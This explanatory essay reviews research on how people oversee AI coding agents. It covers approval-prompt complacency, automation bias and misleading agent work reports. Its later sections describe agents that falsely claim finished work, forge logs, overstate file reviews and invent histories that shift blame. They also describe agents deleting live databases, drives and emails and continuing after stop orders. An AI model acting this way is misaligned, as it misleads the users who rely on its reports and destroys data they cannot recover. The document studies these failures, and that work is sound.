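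The researchers scored each participant's notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) for completeness and validity (whether the analysis was sound). They also asked participants about what they had built. Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, and 6 of the 12 novices had a full analysis that ran, compared with 2 of the 8 experts. Experts scored higher on validity, 59% to 50%, but that difference is too small to mean much in a group of this size. The clearest difference was in understanding, where experts averaged 51% and novices 22%.

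Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage. None of the 11 people who built those models, seven novices and four experts, noticed it. Only two participants in the whole study spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. Expertise seems to have been necessary for noticing this error, but most of the experts who built a model missed it too.

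Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding their own result. The experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One of them knew data science but had no chance to apply it, because he split the work among three subagents, looked at none of the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the final output.

Some novices tried to check the work. One had agents criticize each other's work, and another asked whether the prototype included everything on the list of required outputs. Both finished with complete notebooks, and neither found the leakage. Asking about required outputs was unlikely to reveal it, because nothing was missing from the notebook. Two other novices read the agent's output closely, and both scored 38% on validity. One of them said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading.

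In a separate exercise without AI, all the participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how people used a piece of software. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who did not use the software. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations, such as −0.005, were practically zero. Readers could find the first flaw by thinking about the method, but to find the second they had to compare the explanation with the reported numbers.

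Participants who kept more decisions to themselves understood more but finished less. Both correlations were strong for a study of this size, at 0.73 for understanding and −0.59 for completeness. The 30-minute limit probably made this trade-off worse. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants who were comfortable delegating to AI ended the session more confident in their output, although it was no more complete or valid than that of other participants.

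### The 2022 warning about security

Concern that users feel confident in code whose flaws they have missed began with an experiment on an early AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Those with access to OpenAI's Codex model of the time wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, yet on average rated their answers as more secure than the group without AI did. In a database task, 36% of the group with AI wrote code that let an attacker insert database commands, compared with 7% of the group without.

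That 7% was one of the 14 people in the group without AI. Across all tasks, AI's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). Later experiments with newer tools have not confirmed the effect.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build part of a web app with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Among those whose apps worked, the average security score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three averages are low, even though the researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

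Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, Copilot doubled the share of programs that worked, from 45% to 91%. It made no significant difference to security, and no program was fully secure with or without it. Although participants knew that the researchers would assess security, only 4 of the 44 said their solution to the easier task was insecure, and 7 said so for the harder one.

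In the easier task, none of the programs checked that the server they reached was the one they had requested. The connection works without this check, so running the program can't reveal that it is missing. The check matters only when someone impersonates the server.

Mousavi and colleagues then tried a remedy that requires no expertise, asking Copilot to review participants' code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and 42% of the missing server checks, but it never mentioned several of the flaws in the harder task. A generic request can thus remove some silent defects the user has never heard of, but the user cannot tell which ones remain.

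These results alter the 2022 warning, because they leave little reason to think that AI makes programmers' code less secure than what they would write alone. Programmers who use AI are still overconfident, but so are those who work without it, and Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot had no significant effect on how developers rated the security of their own code. The comparison with unaided work is mostly irrelevant for novices such as the owner of the recipe site, who is confident in an insecure shop that would not exist without an agent.

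### How far expertise helps

Advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners, and only trained data scientists noticed the label leakage. Jost and colleagues also found that developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code, although the correlation was weak (0.2).

Other studies, however, did not find that experience reliably helped. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted how well people judged assertions. Bappy and colleagues grouped their engineers by whether they had learned the profession before or after AI tools arrived, but these groupings did not reliably predict who handled security well. In the Gemini experiment, developers who reported security experience scored no higher than those who reported none.

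These results may differ because expertise helps more with choosing a test than with interpreting the result. Kaufman and colleagues gave people ready-made assertions to judge, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues left people to work out what might be wrong. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison of skill levels included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Nearly all the participants in the programming experiments could program, so these studies may understate the gap between a professional and someone who can't read code at all.

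The kind of expertise also matters. No one would have learned from years of programming that a 90% accuracy score was a bad sign in the employee data, and a data scientist might well overlook the missing server check.

Even the advanced programmers missed 6 of their 14 silent defects in an experiment that gave them a clear specification, a short piece of code and no other tasks. At work, an expert has to choose which outputs to review. If someone who catches 57% of silent defects reviews only one output in three, they catch 19% of the defects overall, hardly more than a beginner who reviews everything.

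## Approval prompts and declining attention

Unlike a review, which usually happens after the agent has done the work, an approval prompt lets a user who reads and understands it stop a command before it touches the live database. But a prompt doesn't protect someone who approves it without reading it, and people seem to read prompts less carefully as the agent keeps succeeding. Psychologists studied the same tendency in control rooms and cockpits decades before coding agents existed.

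### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge examined industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for problems. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She added that operators will not effectively monitor automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less attention.

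Bainbridge also asked whether an unskilled person could do the monitoring. An operator has to know what the process should be doing to notice when it does something else. She argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it works, and that it becomes harder to recall when they stop. The automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and she reported a concern that later generations would lack their skills. The owner of the recipe site is like that later generation, since she has never run a database by hand.

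Experimental evidence came about a decade later from a simplified flight simulator. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer with a joystick, manage fuel and supervise an automatic system that watched four gauges. In each ten-minute block, the system caught either 14 or 9 of 16 faults, and the participant had to catch the rest. The number of faults it caught stayed the same across blocks for one group and alternated between 14 and 9 for the other.

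The researchers told everyone that the system was not completely reliable. The two groups caught similar shares of the faults left to them in the first block, but the group with the constant system did significantly worse in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, the group with the changing system caught more than 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automatic system off for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the constant system improved but did not catch up.

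The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose system missed seven faults per block were about as inattentive as those whose system missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected people to form an opinion of an unchanging system early and then stop questioning it. The result fits that idea, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of reliability. A fault that a participant missed corrected itself after ten seconds, so participants could keep missing faults without finding out.

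*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it changed. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system. A user who only waits for prompts may therefore stay attentive for longer than one who answers them between emails.

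### Not looking and not disagreeing

The volunteers in the simulator showed automation complacency, which differs from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than other evidence. For example, the agent might ask the recipe site's owner for permission to reset "the test database". She would be complacent if she approved without reading the command. If she read it, noticed the address of her live site and approved anyway because the agent called the database a test, that would be automation bias. A break might make her read more carefully, but it wouldn't stop her from deferring to the agent.

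Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners. They also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that simple practice does not remove it, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A database administrator's experience therefore does not protect them from inattention when they approve an agent's commands all day.

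### When checking less is sensible

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't prove complacency. Attention is limited, so someone with several tasks should look only occasionally at a system that rarely fails. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often people should have looked and find that they looked less often.

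*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a model to estimate the best pattern of looking during a simulated flight with one automated task. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have by the model's standard. However, they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain as growing complacency.

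The 1992 results are also a problem for the defense. People whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes were no more alert than people whose system missed two, even though seven misses in ten minutes is not rare. Those who neglected the gauges also did no better at steering or managing fuel, so they gained nothing the researchers could measure, though they may simply have saved effort.

As with reviews, reading a command carefully is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of reading. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful, that a careful reader recognizes half of the harmful ones, and that reading takes 20 seconds, or about 33 cents at $60 an hour. If the command edits a file that the user can restore and a mistake would cost $20, reading prevents an average loss of one cent. If the command changes a live database and a mistake would cost $5,000,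 reading prevents an average loss of $2.50. A sensible user would skip reading the first command but read the second.

Checking less is therefore reasonable if the user decides how much to check based on what each command could do. It becomes harmful if fifty harmless prompts lead the user to pay less attention to every later one, including the one for the agent's first connection to the live database.

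A good record is also weaker evidence of safety than users may think. If 1% of an agent's commands were harmful, the chance of 300 harmless ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 uneventful approvals, a user can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1%. That estimate also assumes that the next command resembles the previous ones and that the user would have noticed any harm.

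### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt for a shell command typically shows the command itself. Whether the command is safe often depends on facts that aren't in the command, as in these invented examples from the recipe site.

| Command in the prompt | What it normally does | When it does damage |
|---|---|---|
| npm install sharp | Adds a package for resizing images | The live site can't run the package and crashes |
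| rm -rf dist | Deletes a folder of built files that the agent can rebuild | The folder also holds the only copies of members' photos |
| git reset --hard | Returns the code to the last commit | The last commit is a week old |
| npm run db:push | Changes the database's structure to match the code | The command reaches the live database and removes a column |

Even an expert couldn't be sure about these from the prompt alone, but would know what to look up, such as which database the last command would reach. A novice would first need to learn what each command does, whether she could undo it, and whether adding a like button requires it.

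The prompt may also arrive when the user has lost track of the work. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants manually sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A user who returns from lunch to a waiting prompt hasn't had that time to catch up.

Carefully reading 100 approval prompts at 20 seconds each takes 33 minutes, and the agent sits idle while the user reads. The user notices this delay immediately, but the reading usually prevents nothing, because most of the actions would not have caused an accident anyway. Approving without reading is the quickest way to finish the task.

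### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suspects that many users click by reflex. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93% and calls the problem "approval fatigue". But a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

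Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve every plan. Plans are written in ordinary language, and Claude Code presents them at a natural pause. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, which they can do without knowing what could go wrong.

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous.

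Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like declining attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers who click fastest may also get through the most prompts, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear.

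Declining attention also can't be the main explanation for the approvals, since testers approved about 83% of the early commands, before fatigue had much time to develop. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may not have cared, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which puts the preventable loss in the calculation above close to zero. The study therefore can't distinguish a sensible reduction in checking from a harmful one. Anthropic published it to support making automatic review the default, and did not report how much the testers knew about programming.

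There is also evidence from real work that approval prompts let serious harm through. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was on the scale of deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those under automatic review. The two groups may have involved different users and tasks, so the difference could have other causes.

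Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A user who permits "Python" to avoid a few harmless prompts has also approved Python programs that haven't been written yet, including ones that could delete files or empty a database. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

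### What developers say they do

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not apply the same care to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

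This may be because reviewing code and approving actions require different kinds of judgment. A reviewer can reread a code change, whereas someone approving a command has to predict its effects in the middle of a task. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely than others to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something other than hearing about incidents probably explains the difference, but the result gives little support to the idea that frightening stories will make users read prompts.

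These findings rely on developers' self-reports, and approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session, but they leave this question for later research. They also hypothesize that previews of what a command will change would lead to better decisions.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers with experience of agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. Those who did usually skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

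Dhanorkar and colleagues found a lack of monitoring among the developers. They hypothesize that this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They also expect less experienced people to have more trouble, but they did not test this because they deliberately chose experienced users.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how experienced people work outside their own field. One developer said of an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit". This developer was attentive but still had little basis for disagreeing with the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such deference as automation bias and suggest that people defer because they lack the knowledge to check.

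### What changes with experience

As people use Claude Code more, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 figures. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

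Experienced users may have replaced a weak form of supervision with a better one, intervening when the agent goes wrong instead of approving routine steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the increase of four percentage points is small compared with the rise in unsupervised sessions. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

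The increase in unsupervised sessions may not result from declining attention either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some people may always have wanted the agent to work more independently but needed time to find the setting that turned this requirement off. Others who disliked the tool presumably left before their 750th session.

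These figures measure experience by the number of sessions, so the most experienced group can still include novices.

Since Anthropic made automatic review the default on several plans, many newcomers see few prompts. Cursor reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats under its own automatic review. A rare prompt is probably more likely to matter, but users get less practice at answering. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then, the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that looked risky, and a user who has barely seen a prompt has to take over. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants, where operators had to take control after something had gone wrong, when they needed more skill than usual.

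### Practice without correction

A trained operator who monitors a machine for years may lose a skill, but the recipe site's owner never learned to judge commands, and answering prompts gives her little chance to learn. The site works whether she approves a harmless command or one that quietly exposes her members' addresses. If she refuses a command, the agent tries something else, and she doesn't find out whether the command was dangerous. She reliably learns only that approving gets the job done sooner.

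This argument follows from Bainbridge's claim that people need feedback on how well their knowledge works, but none of the approval studies tests it, because they don't separate users who knew the task from users who didn't. Anthropic has rated users' expertise and measured approvals, but has not published approval rates by expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues provide some indirect support, since people in their experiment who often delegated to agents were not detectably better at catching silent defects. But a novice who asks what each command does, or who loses data once and investigates, could learn a lot.

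If experts are also prone to inattention, the main difference may lie in what happens when people do pay attention. The chance of stopping a dangerous command is roughly

chance of reading it carefully × chance of recognizing the danger

Suppose an expert and a novice each read 30% of prompts carefully. Of the dangerous commands they read, the expert recognizes 80% and the novice 10%. The expert then stops 24% of all dangerous commands and the novice 3%. If both read every prompt, the expert stops 80% and the novice still stops only 10%. This hypothetical example illustrates why measures that restore attention would mostly help people who already know what to look for.

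As with reviews, reading commands may cost a novice more than it saves. At the earlier prices, reading a command for the live database costs a user 33 cents. If she recognizes one in 20 dangerous commands, reading it prevents an average loss of only 25 cents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That makes sense for a company with a database administrator, but the recipe site has only its owner to review changes.

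Cockpits and control rooms are an imperfect guide to coding agents. In the simulator, a fault was a pointer in the wrong place, which every participant had learned to recognize, so the experiment measured whether people looked. A novice who looks at a shell command may still not recognize a fault. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that attention declines than it is for any claim about novices.

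The automatic system in the simulator also missed 12.5% to 44% of faults, while dangerous commands are probably a much smaller share of what a coding agent runs. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even with systems that are 99% to 100% reliable, but they had not tested such systems.

The biggest difference is that an approval prompt appears when a decision is needed and stays open until the user responds. Bainbridge's operators had to notice a rare change on a display, and the simulator's participants had ten seconds to respond to a fault. The recipe site's owner can leave a prompt open for an hour while she asks someone who knows databases, if she knows such a person and suspects that this prompt is worth asking about. Research on software warnings may be a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention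 to repeated warnings and often did not understand permission requests.

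## When the agent's report is the user's only evidence

If an approval prompt fails to stop a harmful command, or never appears, the user can still limit the damage by noticing it, stopping the agent and repairing what it broke. An expert can do all of this without relying on what the agent reports. The owner of the recipe site would probably begin by asking the agent what happened, and the mistake that caused the damage can also distort the agent's answer.

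### How one mistake spreads

Suppose she asks the agent to fix the error about the missing likes column. The agent decides to reset the test database, but the address it finds in a settings file belongs to the live database.

1. The agent resets the live database, which deletes every member's account. A script then reloads the recipes from a file, so the pages look normal.
2. It runs its tests on the same database. They pass, because they create their own made-up members.
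3. It reports that it has reset the test database and fixed the error.
4. The owner asks whether her members' data is safe. The agent replies that it never touched the live database.
5. A member writes that she can't log in. The owner asks how to fix this, and the agent looks for a fault in the login page.

The owner has a passing test, a report and a direct answer to her question, but all three rest on the same wrong assumption about the address, so checking one against another would not reveal the error. This is a dependent failure, in which the failure of one safeguard makes the failure of another more likely.

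An expert can check the agent's report against other evidence. A log, the record of what a program did, may show which server received the command. A diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new files, shows what changed in the code but not which records disappeared. The best check here is to count the members in the database. An expert could still be misled if they used the address from the agent's settings file and expected a test database to be empty, so it is safer to open the database through the hosting company's dashboard.

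The agent can correct its first mistake in a later answer by querying the database again. The agent that emptied the software comparison site noticed the damage and reported it. The risk of repeating a mistake is greatest when the agent answers from the conversation so far without checking again, and a novice may not be able to tell whether it has checked.

### How often reports mislead

In 86 of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed on GitHub, the agent claimed without support that it had done or investigated something. In 53, it produced forged evidence, such as a fake log. In 50, it presented flawed or unchecked work with an authority that discouraged the user from checking. In one of these, it described code with 16 serious security flaws as ready for production. A failure can belong to more than one of these groups. Al Hasan and Biswas call the first group "deception",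 but they stress that their terms describe the agent's output, not its intent.

Those figures come from complaints. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for ordinary sessions. The study compared 435 reports from the SWE-chat logs with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. Some of the errors it describes were minor, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list, so 37% is not the share of reports that would lead to harm.

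They also classified 339 misleading claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. In one case, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. A novice who opened the site to check would have found it working.

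Agents also leave things out of their reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents work on 37 real programming problems, then tested how much another AI model could learn about the work from the agents' reports. That model answered 52.0% of factual questions correctly from the reports alone and 92.7% from the full record. One agent had realized that on some websites, changing a password on one device could cause a server error on another, but its reports did not convey this.

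The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the same questions correctly when asked directly. This suggests that a user can learn a lot by asking, but the researchers drew their questions from the record, so they already knew what to ask. The owner of the recipe site can't ask about a password problem she has never heard of. The test also covered only facts in the record. If an agent never finds out that an address leads to live data, asking about its record won't reveal that.

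*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. Twelve models were asked to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. Among those incomplete runs, 52.8% of the reports falsely claimed a full review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

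The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. Runs that admitted to a gap missed 77%, but their users had a warning. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a small job such as adding a like button.

Bad news from an agent may be more reliable than good news. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built other agents, the agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine of the unsupported final reports. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial completion or failure. This finding covers only final reports, and other bad news from an agent can be false, as when Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

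A second model can catch some unfaithful claims if it reads the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, a question that takes no expertise to ask. It flagged 60% of them, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong. With detailed guidance on what to look for, it flagged 87%. This check is more independent than asking the first agent again, but a record that calls the live database "test" could mislead both models.

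### Does training reward a convincing report?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model with human feedback could make its wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had little time, without a matching gain in correctness. If evaluators can't tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, they reward both. The recipe site's owner has a similar difficulty judging the agent's report.

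According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes this. They also suggest another explanation, in which training never rewarded false reports. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it claimed, it may never have learned the difference between finishing a task and saying it had finished. It would then claim to have finished when it hadn't only on longer or more tedious tasks.

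Newer models do much better on some tests. The website Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, which is Anthropic's account of how it tested the model. When asked to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. But in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs (75%).

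The two evaluations probably differ in what the model has to detect. A failing test appears in the session, but a file the model never opened produces no error message. A low rate of false reports on one evaluation is therefore weak evidence about the other. The unopened file is also harder for a novice to notice.

Both developers have since reported progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. These improvements should reduce accidents and false reports of them, but users may check the agent's work less often as a result.

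### Why a confession is weak evidence

After an accident, many users ask the agent why it acted as it did. The answers from Lemkin's and Crane's agents, which mentioned panic and violated principles, read like first-hand accounts of what went wrong.

Part of such an answer can be useful. The agent usually has a record of its commands, so it can often state which commands it ran and in what order, and an expert can compare this with the logs. The results from Xu and colleagues support asking such specific questions. A question about why the agent acted is harder to answer reliably, because the record shows what the agent did but may contain no reliable trace of the cause. The agent then writes an explanation that fits the conversation, which by now includes angry messages from the user, a list of broken rules and reports of a missing database.

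Agents also give unfounded explanations when nobody has accused them. In 25 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent presented a cause as established without evidence that distinguished it from other possible causes. In one case, a program played no sound, and an assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component carried no audio. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that excused a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. Another agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame.

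Even an agent's admission that a claim was wrong doesn't always establish what happened. Yang and colleagues compared 395 claims that agents had taken back or corrected with the records. They could not determine what was wrong with 56 of the claims because the records did not show the state of the work.

A user who relies on an agent's confession may fix the wrong thing. When an agent writes that it guessed instead of checking, the natural response is to add a rule against guessing, but that leaves a password with broad access where the agent found it. Rerunning the task without the suspected hazard, as ROGUE-AI did, gives better evidence of the cause.

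### What it takes to stop an agent

Some failures end before anyone can react. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In 42 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand control to a person.

One of these failed attempts involved an AI safety specialist, a director of alignment at Meta, who saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. Her expertise helped her recognize the problem, but she needed a working stop control within reach.

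A typed "stop" is another message for the agent to process. Pressing Esc is more direct, but it may not cancel work that a remote service has already accepted. Ending the agent's program won't restore a table the database has already deleted. An operator would also change the database password, in case another copy of the agent or a script it left running still has access. The recipe site's owner might close her laptop and assume everything has stopped.

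### Actions that remove the way back

Wang and colleagues also counted 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the harm or get an adequate remedy. In one, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, but it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Some actions destroy both data and the means of restoring it, as the deletion of the 48,000 files did. Other losses become permanent later. A deleted file's contents may stay on the disk until new data overwrites them, so an agent that keeps installing packages can overwrite what a recovery program might have found.

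A repair can also do damage. Suppose the owner finds that her member records are gone and types "put everything back now". She hasn't said where the data should come from, and the agent may not know that a backup exists. It could rerun the setup script, fill the members' table with sample accounts, or restore an old copy over the only record of what people have added since. Any of these might make the site look better for a while.

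Al Hasan and Biswas describe two agents that made a bad situation worse or nearly did. One detected a process using 401% of a processor core, then started more background servers. The other relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production system with redundant code. These cases don't show how often a panicked request leads to further damage, because the reports don't record the user's state of mind.

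### The same loss with and without the agent's help

Suppose two people run identical recipe sites, each with about 3,000 members and ten new sign-ups a day. Their hosting company copies each database at 3 am and keeps every copy for seven days where the agent can't access it. At 2 pm on Thursday, an agent resets each live database and reports that it has fixed an error. One owner is an experienced operator, and the other doesn't know the backups exist.

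| Time | The operator | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 2:05 pm | Counts the members in the hosting dashboard and finds none; stops the agent and changes the password | Opens a recipe page and sees that the error has gone |
| 2:15 pm | Takes the site offline and saves a copy of the damaged database | Closes her laptop |
| 2:30 pm | Restores the 3 am backup to a separate database and counts the members again | |
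| 3:00 pm | Connects the site to the restored database and puts it back online | |
| 6:00 pm | | Hears that a member can't log in; the agent rewrites the login page |
| 9:00 pm | | Gets six more complaints and types "put everything back now"; the agent adds sample members |
| Friday, 3:00 am | | The hosting company backs up the damaged database |
| 10:00 am | | Asks about backups; the agent searches the project folder and says there are none |
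| Next Thursday, 3:00 am | | The hosting company deletes the last good backup |

The operator is offline for about 45 minutes and loses the sign-ups from four or five people in the 11 hours since the backup. The copy of the damaged database keeps anything members added after the reset.

The owner has longer than she might think. The last good backup was 11 hours old when the agent reset the database, so it remains available for

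7 days − 11 hours = 6 days and 13 hours

The user hears of a problem after only four hours, but she still loses the data because the agent treats the complaint as a login fault and then looks for backups only in the project folder. On Friday it tells her there are no backups, although the hosting company has them.

If she finds the restore button on Friday afternoon, she may well choose the latest backup, which contains the sample members. She needs Thursday's backup, but restoring it over the current database would erase the accounts of anyone who has signed up again in the meantime. An operator would expect both problems. The owner could ask the agent about them, and it might explain them well, but she couldn't tell good advice from the advice that sent her to the login page.

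If the hosting company had kept no backups, neither the operator nor the owner could restore the member list. But the operator would know this by 2:30 and could start rebuilding the list from emails and payment records, while the owner would still be waiting for the agent to repair the login page.

The hosting company is her one source of help that doesn't depend on the agent's mistaken account. If she wrote to it at 6 pm on Thursday that members had disappeared, its staff could check the database and the backup themselves.

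## Whether to model the risk of the pair

The operator and the owner of the recipe site used the same agent and the same hosting company, but only the owner lost her members' data. The risk may have come from the combination of this owner and this agent, or, more simply, the owner would be the riskier user with any agent. Both explanations fit the case equally well. An insurer pricing the risk of data loss would much prefer the simpler one, because it could then rate each agent and each user once. For 20 agents and 10,000 users, that takes 10,020 ratings, while testing every pair would take 200,000. The extra work makes sense only if separate ratings predict losses badly.

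### Multiplying two ratings

Let a be the agent's error rate, the share of tasks in which it makes a harmful mistake. Let m be the user's miss rate, the share of those mistakes the user doesn't catch in time. The obvious prediction is that a share a × m of tasks will end in harm.

Suppose half of the owner's tasks are familiar ones, such as rearranging a recipe page, and half involve infrastructure, such as databases and passwords. The rates below are invented.

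| Task | Agent's error rate (a) | Owner's miss rate (m) | Harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Infrastructure | 10% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Average | 6% | 57.5% | 4.55% |

An insurer that knew only the two average ratings would multiply 6% by 57.5% and expect harm in 3.45% of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, it would expect 345 losses and pay for 455. The prediction is too low because the owner is worst at catching mistakes in the tasks where the agent makes the most of them. The general formula is

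E[am] = E[a]E[m] + Cov(a,m)

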